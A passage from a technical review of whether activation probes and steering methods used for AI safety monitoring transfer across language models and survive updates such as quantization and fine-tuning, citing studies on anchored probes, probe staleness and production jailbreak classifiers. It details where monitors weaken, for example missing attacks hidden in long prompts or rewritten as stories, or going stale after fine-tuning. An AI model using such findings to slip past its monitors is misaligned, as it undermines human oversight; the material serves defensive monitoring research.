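A steering vector v, which is added to the activations, becomes Fv in the target. The forward map turns h_D into F h_D + f and h_D + v into F h_D + Fv + f, so the constant f cancels when the first is subtracted from the second, leaving Fv.

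Both rules give the same answer in the example with two swapped activations, but they differ when the map stretches or shears the space. Suppose the development model stores (a, c), where c is the concept and a is unrelated, while the target model stores (a + c, c). In the development model, the probe and the steering vector are both (0, 1). In the target model, the concept is still the second activation, so the probe stays (0, 1). But raising c by 1 now raises both activations by 1, so the steering vector becomes (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the probe. Mistakenly applying the forward map to the probe would make its score a + 2c, which mixes in the unrelated quantity.

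If R is the exact inverse of F, then (Rᵀw)·(Fv) = w·v, so steering moves the probe's score by the same amount in both models. Maps fitted to real activations are approximate and generally aren't exact inverses, so it is better to fit F and R separately than to invert one to get the other.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) give a version of the rules for nonlinear maps in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. To use an old probe or steering vector, they map the new model's activations into the old model's space and apply it there. For steering, they then map the resulting change back. Steering therefore depends on two fitted maps and probing on only one, but this doesn't show how much effectiveness each loses in practice.

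### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each example by its angles to a fixed set of other examples, the anchors, much as one can describe a place by its distances to known landmarks. In their safety experiments, the method works as follows:

1. Take 600 training prompts as anchors. Every model gets the same anchors in the same order.
2. Run each anchor through the development model and record the activations at the prompt's last token in every layer. Join all layers into one long vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
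3. Build the same kind of vector for each token of a response, and compute its angle to each anchor as arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)), where u and v are the two vectors. Average the angles over all tokens. Each response is now a list of 600 angles, regardless of the model's width and depth.
4. Train a linear probe on these lists, using labels for the development model's responses. Then freeze the probe, including the means and standard deviations that scale its inputs.
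5. Run the anchors through the target model, compute the angles there and apply the frozen probe.

The target model needs only one pass over the anchors, without labels or training. Joining all layers also avoids having to match individual layers across models.

If labeled data exist for several development models, researchers must still choose which model's probe to use. Bakker and Louizos test each candidate probe on the other labeled models and pick the one with the highest average AUROC. This choice doesn't use the target's labels either.

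Angles don't change when one rotates all activations or multiplies them by the same factor. Anchored probes are therefore unaffected by those differences between models, but they are affected by some others that the theorem allows. In the shear example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle in the development model, but the forward map turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. For anchored probes to transfer, the models have to be more alike than two models related by an arbitrary affine map.

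Real models do seem to be more alike than that. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors of two models using only the angles among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. On Toxic-chat, they matched 46.8% correctly between models from the same family and 5.3% between models from different families. Despite the errors, probes transferred using the recovered matching reached an average AUROC of 79.0, compared with 83.2 for the true matching and 54.8 for random ones.

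### How much of the signal transfers

In the main safety test, each of the six models in the pool responded to the same prompts, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 labeled each response safe or unsafe. The probes had to predict those labels.

When trained and tested on the same model, anchored probes reached an AUROC of 94.9 on BeaverTails and 87.5 on Toxic-chat. Ordinary probes reached 96.5 and 88.6, so converting activations to angles lowers AUROC only slightly. Anchored probes from another model, chosen without target labels, reached 86.4 and 83.6, which is 81% and 90% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own anchored probe.

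Without the selection step, the averages were 81.1 and 81.6. The gain from selection on BeaverTails is uncertain because the 86.4 has a standard error of 4.6 points. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the targets' own anchored probes caught 82.0% of unsafe responses on BeaverTails, compared with 63.5% for the selected probes from other models. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%.

Some of these losses may come from differences in the texts rather than the change of coordinates, because each model generated its own responses. A less capable or more cautious model may produce different kinds of unsafe responses, and a probe might miss those even if the models' activations were perfectly matched.

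Some models were much better sources of probes than others. Mistral's probes averaged 66.4 on other models, while the other five models' probes averaged between 82.1 and 87.6. The anchored probe trained on Mistral's BeaverTails responses scored only 42.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, worse than guessing, although the reverse transfer scored 82.9. Testing candidate probes on other labeled models can reveal a bad source before anyone uses it. Model family mattered less than the choice of source, with transfer averaging 84.9 within a family and 80.8 between families.

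Bakker and Louizos also trained small neural networks on the angles, and these more flexible probes were more fragile than linear ones. With inputs scaled by the development model's statistics, they scored only 57.7 on BeaverTails and 62.9 on Toxic-chat when applied to other models. Scaling the inputs by the target model's own anchor statistics, which requires no labels, raised the scores to 76.5 and 78.0. In a smaller check, the same change shifted linear probes' scores by at most about one point. The neural networks had evidently become sensitive to one model's range of angles, which is unrelated to safety.

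Transfer worked about as well in the mathematics experiment, which used a separate pool of four models. Probes predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a solution would be correct scored 78.0 on other models in the pool. The target models' own anchored probes scored 81.8, and ordinary probes trained on the target models scored 77.9.

The results for trivia questions look even better, but they are harder to interpret. The probe predicts which answer option is correct just before the model chooses one. With two options per question, transferred probes scored 99.3 on SciQ and 96.2 on MMLU, almost the same as the target models' own probes. On TruthfulQA they scored 73.1, against 89.1 for the targets' own. The models' accuracy in answering the questions followed the same order, at 96% on SciQ, 87% on MMLU and 69% on TruthfulQA. Across 36 combinations of target model and question set, the rank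 correlation between the model's accuracy and the transferred probes' AUROC was 0.976.

Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer may be less reliable for models that do poorly on the task. Another possible explanation is that the probe only detects which option the model is about to choose. Such a probe would predict the correct option very well whenever the model is nearly always right. Information about the model's upcoming choice transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 98.3 and 99.9. The high trivia scores are therefore weak evidence that a probe trained on one model can read another model's internal representation of what is true.

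The same caution applies to a result on model size. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-1B to predict the correct MMLU answer scored only 68.2 on that model but 94.8 on Llama-3.1-70B, close to the 96.0 of the 70B model's own probe. The 70B model's probe scored 50.5 on the 1B model, which is about chance.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features the small model's probe uses remain predictive in larger models, while the large models' probes rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. Alternatively, the probe may mostly detect the chosen answer, which is more often correct in the large model. If the result held for safety properties, developers could collect labels cheaply on a small model and monitor a large one. But the test covered only one model family and one task, which wasn't about safety.

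### Families added after all choices were fixed

The table shows how well the frozen safety probes did on the three families that Bakker and Louizos kept out of the pool. The last column gives the retention ratio relative to an anchored probe trained on the target.

| Target | Dataset | Unsafe responses | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 95.1 | 79.2 | 65% |
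| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 85.6 | 63.0 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 85.2 | 57.5 | 21% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 9.0% | 89.6 | 87.6 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 11.8% | 86.9 | 72.6 | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 10.3% | 73.1 | 66.9 | 73% |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe responses. Only about two to ten of the 200 responses in each test set were unsafe. One of the three test sets for OLMo had none, so the average excludes it. The standard error for GPT-OSS is 12.6 points, so its 57.5 could reflect a useless probe or a fairly good one.

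Toxic-chat had about 20 unsafe responses per test set and is more informative, though the result for Gemma still has a standard error of 11.4 points. Transfer to OLMo was as good as transfer within the original pool. On GPT-OSS, the transferred probe scored almost 17 points below the pool's average, but only about 6 of those points were lost in transfer, because a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached only 73.1.

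Retention was lower on the new families than in the original pool in five of the six cases, so the pool's results alone would have led someone to expect too much. The results don't show why the new families were harder. They were newer models that gave unsafe responses less often, and two of the three were larger than any model in the safety pool.

The clearest failure was in mathematics, where rare labels weren't the problem. The frozen probes scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 78.7. GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences in architecture and training. The failure was specific to the task, since trivia probes transferred to GPT-OSS without visible loss.

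Bakker and Louizos tested whether the similarity between two models' anchor angles predicts how well safety probes transfer between them. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the rank correlation between this similarity and the transferred probe's AUROC was only 0.15. Other similarity measures that need no labels weren't reliable either. For now, the only dependable way to check a transferred probe is to label some data from the target model, even though transfer is meant to avoid that labeling.

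### Maps learned from unlabeled text

Unlike angles, a fitted map can correct for stretching and shearing, but someone has to fit a separate map for each pair of models, using texts that both have processed.

Lee and Kondor fit such maps from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. They first trained 11 probes on Qwen for properties such as toxicity, jailbreak attempts and positive or negative sentiment. They then ignored every direction in Qwen's activations that none of the probes uses, and aligned the models only on what remained. This reduces thousands of activations to 11 numbers and works for models of different widths. Their second theorem justifies this step by showing that if the probes on two models can express the same set of scores, an invertible linear map relates the parts of the activations that the probes use, even if no such map relates the rest.

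The table shows the AUROC for five of the properties, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained network is a control with random weights.

| Property | Qwen2.5-7B (development model) | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
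| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

On Mistral, the transferred probes scored between 0.67 and 0.97. Scores for four of the five properties fell by at most 0.07, but the score for detecting jailbreak attempts fell by 0.3. Within the Qwen family, the jailbreak probe lost only 0.05 on the 14-billion-parameter model. Averaging over the properties would have hidden the failure on Mistral, and jailbreak attempts are among the things a safety monitor most needs to detect. Lee and Kondor describe the results as partial portability and advise validating each transferred monitor before deployment.

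The harmful-content probe scored 0.632 even on the untrained network, whose random weights can't contain a learned concept of harm. Presumably, particular words leave traces in random activations. About half of the probe's above-chance score on Mistral may therefore come from such surface cues.

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labeled examples from the target model. Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to choose among eight answers that each target model wrote per prompt. On Mistral, the share of harmful requests that received a substantive answer fell from 73.8% to 58.4%, while 5% of harmless requests ended in a refusal. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the share fell from 39.5% to 19.8%. A transferred probe can thus be useful even when it is far from perfect, though Mistral still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

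Restricting the map to what the 11 probes measure can make it worse at transferring other probes. In a separate test, Lee and Kondor built the restricted map from eight probes and used it to transfer a ninth, for privacy violations. The transferred probe scored 0.677 on Mistral, compared with 0.929 when they used a map of the full activations. They regard the low score as an advantage because the restricted map shows which properties the original probes don't cover. They call a probe that transfers well without such coverage a "silent failure", even though it works. A user who wants to move one probe would do better with the full map, at least for the properties they tested. The restricted map is more useful for identifying which transfers need checking.

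Neither kind of map determines which layers to connect. The usual rule is to pair layers at the same relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues instead trained a small network that rebuilds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all layers of the other, with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained it for 42 ordered pairs of seven small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using about 1,000 conversations. The learned weights roughly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on several neighboring layers of the other model. The reconstructions were clearly worse when the network could use only one layer.

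The improvement was smaller for transferring probes. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions. The probes scored 0.66 to 0.69 with the mixture of layers, depending on whether the receiving model was larger, smaller or about the same size. They scored 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were paired by relative depth and everything else was unchanged. The task may be part of the difficulty, because models know different facts, and a question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another.

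The method of translating activations between paired layers mattered more. Command-V, an earlier method, also pairs layers by relative depth but fits a separate linear regression for each pair. Its transferred probes scored only 0.59 to 0.61. About 1,000 conversations may be too few to fit that many regressions between vectors with more than a thousand entries each. Lee and Kondor also found that transfer improved with more unlabeled text. Results from the anchored probes also suggest that the choice of layers is a minor problem. When Bakker and Louizos used labeled data from the development models to select the best single layer, the transferred probes did no better overall than those that used all layers together.

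## Does a monitor survive an update to its own model?

Llama and Mistral came out of separate training runs, so a probe for one doesn't work directly on the other. An updated version of the same model has the same layers and width and mostly the same weights, so an old probe can still be run on it. Whether the probe still works depends largely on the kind of update and on what the probe is meant to detect.

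### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured their staleness, the accuracy an unchanged probe loses after an update to the model it reads. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, distinguishing requests a model should refuse from similar-looking harmless ones, and detecting high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. For each task, Duan trained five probes at each of six depths, using a different subset of the examples for each probe.

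Five of the twelve updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Duan trained adapters for general instruction following, for safety and for removing personal information from text, and tested each as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model.

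Each combination of model, task, update, depth and training subset is one cell. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells and could not run the rest because three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma. A large drop means a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUROC ends up below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
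|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan argues that quantization barely moves the activations because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same probes, so the cause must be the changed weights, not how the model runs them.

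These results are less firm than they look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from just eight adapters, four for each model. The contrast with quantization is far too large for the small number of adapters to matter much, and three separately trained safety adapters caused similar losses. But the higher rate for QLoRA is based on only two adapters. Both models are also small, and Duan doesn't claim that the findings hold for other models.

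Results varied almost as much across the four tasks as across the updates. This table covers all updates, including quantization. The recall column shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of true cases a probe caught at a threshold that flags 1% of negative examples.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
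| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | 7.9% |

Only 16 of the 768 large drops followed quantization, so the rate among the fine-tuned cells alone must be at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal.

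Part of that gap comes from the AUROC scale. If scores are normally distributed, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of the separation between its two classes before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while a probe that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The privacy probes were still more fragile, with a median loss equivalent to roughly 31% of the separation, against 8% for the refusal probes. Duan suggests that the privacy probes depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Some of the adapters also retrained how the model handles personal information, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when an adapter retrained the model's safety behavior.

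Some losses show up mainly at a strict threshold, as with probes moved between models. The high-stakes probes caught almost 12 percentage points fewer cases at that threshold, although their median AUROC barely changed.

### Moved, but seldom erased

To test whether a model still represents the property after an update makes the old probe stale, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the information was still there but had moved away from the direction the old probe reads.

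Duan could then repair the old probes without labels by fitting a map from the updated model's activations to the old ones, as in transfer between different models. One map per layer works for every probe at that layer, but the developer needs the old version of the model, or at least its stored activations.

Of the 216 cells tested, 105 had lost too little to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, because a cell counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. The averages are more convincing. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations both made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models.

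Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model, using the task, the type of update, the probe's depth, and the probe's accuracy and geometry on the original model. Duan compared these predictions with lookup tables of average losses in similar cases. For a type of update missing from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best table. For a new task, it was 0.67 against 0.62.

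For a new model, however, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gain than Duan's target of 0.05. The study had only two models, so the predictor was trained on one and tested on the other. The predictor is most useful for deciding which probes to recheck first. If a developer had time to recheck only 30% of them, choosing by predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods would.

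### Larger updates that did less damage

Some probes have worked almost as well after much heavier updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on three Qwen2.5 base models and one Llama 3.1 base model, none of which had chat training. Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model. One was the developer's own chat version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

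The frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. On the main test, their above-chance AUROC was 92% to 98% of that achieved by new probes trained on the successors.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in activation space had still turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Geometry explains why this did so little harm. Suppose the two classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal size, with centers d standard deviations apart. A probe aimed along the line between the centers has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe is off by an angle θ, the separation it measures falls to d·cos θ.

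If a new probe would score an AUROC of 0.95, the separation d is 2.33. After a turn of 30 degrees, the old probe's separation is 0.87 × 2.33 = 2.01, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A turn of about 39 degrees would cause a large drop by Duan's definition. On the reasoning models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts, perhaps because some of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

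These results conflict less with Duan's than they first appear to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Duan used XSTest for the refusal task, where the probes were most stable. Tsatsos also selected a good layer for each probe, while Duan's figures average over six fixed depths. Tsatsos didn't test privacy probes, which might have done much worse.

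Even if AUROC stays stable, the old alarm threshold may no longer work. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more prompts cross the threshold. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 38% to 68% of the same prompts on the reasoning models.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested frozen probes on a model deliberately compromised by fine-tuning on a few examples. The probes scored between 0.824 and 0.942, depending on depth and training run, while a classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.813. The probes had been trained on the test prompts, so their scores are inflated, and the weakest probes may have provided very little information beyond the prompt's words.

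How well a probe survives an update can also depend on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a study outside safety, used probes from early in a model's training to forecast the performance of later versions. One type kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final version, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Bakker and Louizos likewise report that their anchored probes hold up better after updates than ordinary ones.

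Safety training can be more fragile than a monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to train safer behavior into Llama 3 8B after removing its original refusals. Further fine-tuning on only harmless data raised one such model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83 on a 0-to-1 scale. Meta's own chat version stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

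### How laboratories build probes for their own models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper is mostly about changes in data. Its findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. A standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. A redesigned version, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts but 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

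All of this development took place on one model. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system, to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. The winning designs improved less on the test data than they had during the search, and the researchers attributed part of the apparent progress to lucky random starts.

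To test the designs elsewhere, the researchers trained new probes on Gemma 2 9B, another Google model, using public datasets on ethics, news and other subjects. The AlphaEvolve designs beat logistic regression by about 3 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. The standard attention probe, which had failed on long prompts, did about as well because these datasets didn't pose that problem. The designs evidently still work when retrained on a second model, but the test didn't cover long prompts, where they had shown their main advantage on Gemini.

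The same test suggests that refitting a probe with settings tuned for a different kind of probe can make it look worse than it is. A linear probe trained with the team's usual setup scored only 0.81, while logistic regression, which is also linear, scored 0.95. Kramár and colleagues attribute the low score to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Someone who saw only the 0.81 might have concluded that linear probes don't work on Gemma.

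The paper reports no experiment in which a probe trained on one version of Gemini is used on another. Anthropic's published work is somewhat more informative, and describes a case where the method carried over to a new model but the probe itself did not. The research in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe reads that model's activations.

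The production system performed well. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attempts, and the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It also includes a separate text classifier, so these results can't be attributed to the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues treat text classifiers as much less tied to one model than probes. They compare a classifier that guarded Claude Opus 4 with a system that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and argue that the difference between the guarded models hardly affects the result.

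### Should a monitor be specialized for one model?

A laboratory that deploys only its own model has good reason to tune a probe to that model. The model has already computed the activations, so reading them takes almost no additional compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al.) reports a compute saving of six orders of magnitude compared with using a medium-sized language model as the monitor.

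A specialized probe can also be accurate. On recorded jailbreaks, the Sonnet 4 probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe made different mistakes from the classifier. A probe transferred from another model would probably have done worse, as happened in Bakker and Louizos's safety tests.

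A new release doesn't always require new labels either. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. Whether a prompt is such a request doesn't depend on the model, so the laboratory can run the same prompts through its next model and train a new probe on the old labels. The comparison probes in Tsatsos's study used the same 450 prompts for every model, although Tsatsos argues that retraining for every successor means collecting labeled prompts again.

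The cost of labels is a stronger objection for monitors that judge the model's own behavior, such as whether its answer is unsafe or deceptive. A new model writes different answers, and someone has to label them. Testing is expensive for any kind of monitor. Old attacks may not work on the new model, and they are little help in predicting how the new probe will perform against attackers who target it. The 70,000-prompt study has this weakness, as its authors acknowledge. The attackers whose prompts it used had been targeting Claude 3.5 models, while its probes read Claude 3 Sonnet.

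The work must also be repeated often, since each of Tsatsos's four base models had at least two successors within months. A laboratory that lets customers fine-tune its model has a bigger problem, because every customer's adapter is an update of the kind that caused large drops in more than 40% of Duan's cells. The laboratory could hardly build and test a new probe by hand for each adapter, so label-free realignment looks most useful here.

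Outside evaluators and companies that use several models have no single model to specialize in, and they may lack the developer's training data. Bakker and Louizos point out that a portable probe would let people develop a monitor on models and data they can access and use it where access is restricted. For these users, a high score on the developer's own model has limited value without results on other models.

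## Do steering methods work beyond the models they were introduced on?

A steering method can fail on a new model in one more way than a probe can. Both have to find a concept in the model's activations, but a steering method also has to change what the model does, and that depends on how the later layers respond to the altered activations.

Da Silva and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether steering methods work on other models, trying DoLa, function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual, and the other two make a model perform simple word tasks, so none was built to stop harmful behavior. But safety researchers steer models with similar operations, such as adding a vector to a model's activations.

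### Three methods and their assumptions

*DoLa* (2023) builds on the logit lens, a tool for looking inside a model. A model normally multiplies its last layer's activations by a matrix to get a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. With h_ℓ for the activations of layer ℓ and W for the matrix, the probabilities at that layer are

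q_ℓ = softmax(h_ℓ W)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each new word, DoLa looks through a set of earlier layers and picks the layer P whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, L. It then gives each word x the score

F(x) = log(q_L(x) / q_P(x))

and applies softmax again to get the final probabilities. A setting called α controls how many improbable words it rules out beforehand.

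DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers, so the right answer's probability grows more between layer P and the last layer, L, than that of a popular wrong answer. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Layer P gives Sydney a probability of 0.40 and Canberra 0.05, and layer L gives them 0.45 and 0.30. Sydney would normally win, but DoLa scores Sydney at log(0.45/0.40) = 0.12 and Canberra at log(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, so Canberra wins.

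Function vectors rest on a different assumption, that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position in the text to another.) Researchers build and use a function vector as follows:

1. Give the model prompts that each contain ten worked examples of the task, and record the average output of every head.
2. Give it prompts with random pairs that don't reveal the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how far this restores the correct answer. Repeat this for every head.
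3. Add up the average outputs of the n heads that helped most. The sum is the function vector v.
4. Give the model a new prompt without examples and change the activations at one layer to h_ℓ + λv, where λ is the strength of the push.

Task vectors are simpler because they don't require choosing heads. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with five examples, saves the activations h_ℓ at one layer, and writes them over the activations at the same layer when the model processes a prompt without examples. This method assumes that a single layer holds a usable summary of the whole task.

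### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On each model, they tried four ranges of earlier layers and then six values of α. The table shows two results for the best settings. MC1 is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model prefers the one correct option. The news test measures how often the model prefers the correct continuation of a news text.

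| Model | MC1, without DoLa | MC1, with DoLa | News test, without DoLa | News test, with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 69% | 68% |
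| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 82% | 82% |

Only Llama 1, the family DoLa was introduced on, improved clearly on both tests. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on the news test. The small loss on Qwen 2 7B is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives a lower starting score, and compared with that score DoLa looks slightly helpful.

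Poorly chosen settings can't explain these results. Da Silva and colleagues chose DoLa's settings using the same scores they report, which favors DoLa, and they found the same pattern across the range of settings. Even on Llama 1, DoLa improved the MC1 score only with α at 0, which rules out no words. With α at 0.1, the score was 0.25, about the same as without DoLa.

The scoring error in the original work didn't affect Llama 1's MC1, which is 0.32 either way. It inflated MC2, which measures how much of the total probability goes to the correct options. An answer's score is the sum of its words' scores. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an additional word cannot raise the sum. The original calculation instead added raw F scores, which were positive, so it favored longer answers. For example, a two-word answer with scores of 3 and 2 gets 5, while a four-word answer with a score of 2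 per word gets 8. This inflated MC2 because the correct answer in TruthfulQA is often the longest.

To confirm this, Da Silva and colleagues produced the same effect without DoLa. They shifted Llama 1's ordinary scores above zero, added 20 to each, and summed them. MC2 rose from 0.41 to 0.62, the same score they got for DoLa with the faulty calculation.

Testing on more models would not have exposed this error, because a faulty measurement can also give consistent results across families. With the faulty calculation, DoLa reached an MC2 of 0.60 to 0.65 on all seven of the smaller models, so it would have seemed to transfer very well. With the correct calculation, its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.53.

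DoLa's main assumption also conflicts with the layer analysis described earlier, in which the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay very low until a late layer, where both rise sharply. If Sydney and Canberra both start at 0.001 in the example, their DoLa scores are log(450) = 6.1 and log(300) = 5.7, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

This explains why DoLa does little on most models, but not why it helps Llama 1, since the paper describes the same pattern for all the models in this test. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that newer models behave this way because they go through a second stage of training on better data. They checked OLMo, whose developers had published intermediate versions, and found the late rise after only 100 billion tokens of training, long before the second stage. This result doesn't support their explanation, though it comes from only one model.

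### Function and task vectors

Function vectors and task vectors did better than DoLa, but their success varied widely. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached various percentages of the accuracy the same model achieves with five examples in its prompt. It adds task vectors and other thresholds to the earlier 90% results for function vectors.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
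|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Retuning clearly helped function vectors, but in 24% of the combinations, no setting recovered even half of the accuracy. The search covered eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers, and scored them all on the same 50 test words. Some of the best settings probably scored well partly by luck, so the true success rate after retuning may be lower.

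The function vector method assumes that a few attention heads carry a task, but a model can violate this assumption. On GPT-J, an older model studied extensively in the original research on function vectors, two of the 448 heads were enough for nearly the best result on naming capitals. On Mistral-7B v0.3, the same task needed 128 of 1,024 heads before the vector had any effect, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. A method that adds up half of a model's heads can still be useful, but it no longer relies on just a few of them. Translation from English tended to need more heads than the other tasks.

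Results showed few consistent patterns by model family or size. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters and on every task with GPT-J, but they failed on many tasks with Qwen 2 7B. (Da Silva and colleagues didn't test them on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, for technical reasons.) Function vectors worked fairly well on OLMo and OLMo 2, but their results on Gemma 2 were uneven and were worst on its largest model.

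On average, chat-trained models responded better to function vectors than base models did, but task vectors usually worked no better on chat-trained models, and often worse. A steering method developed on a base model may therefore not work equally well on the chat version that people use.

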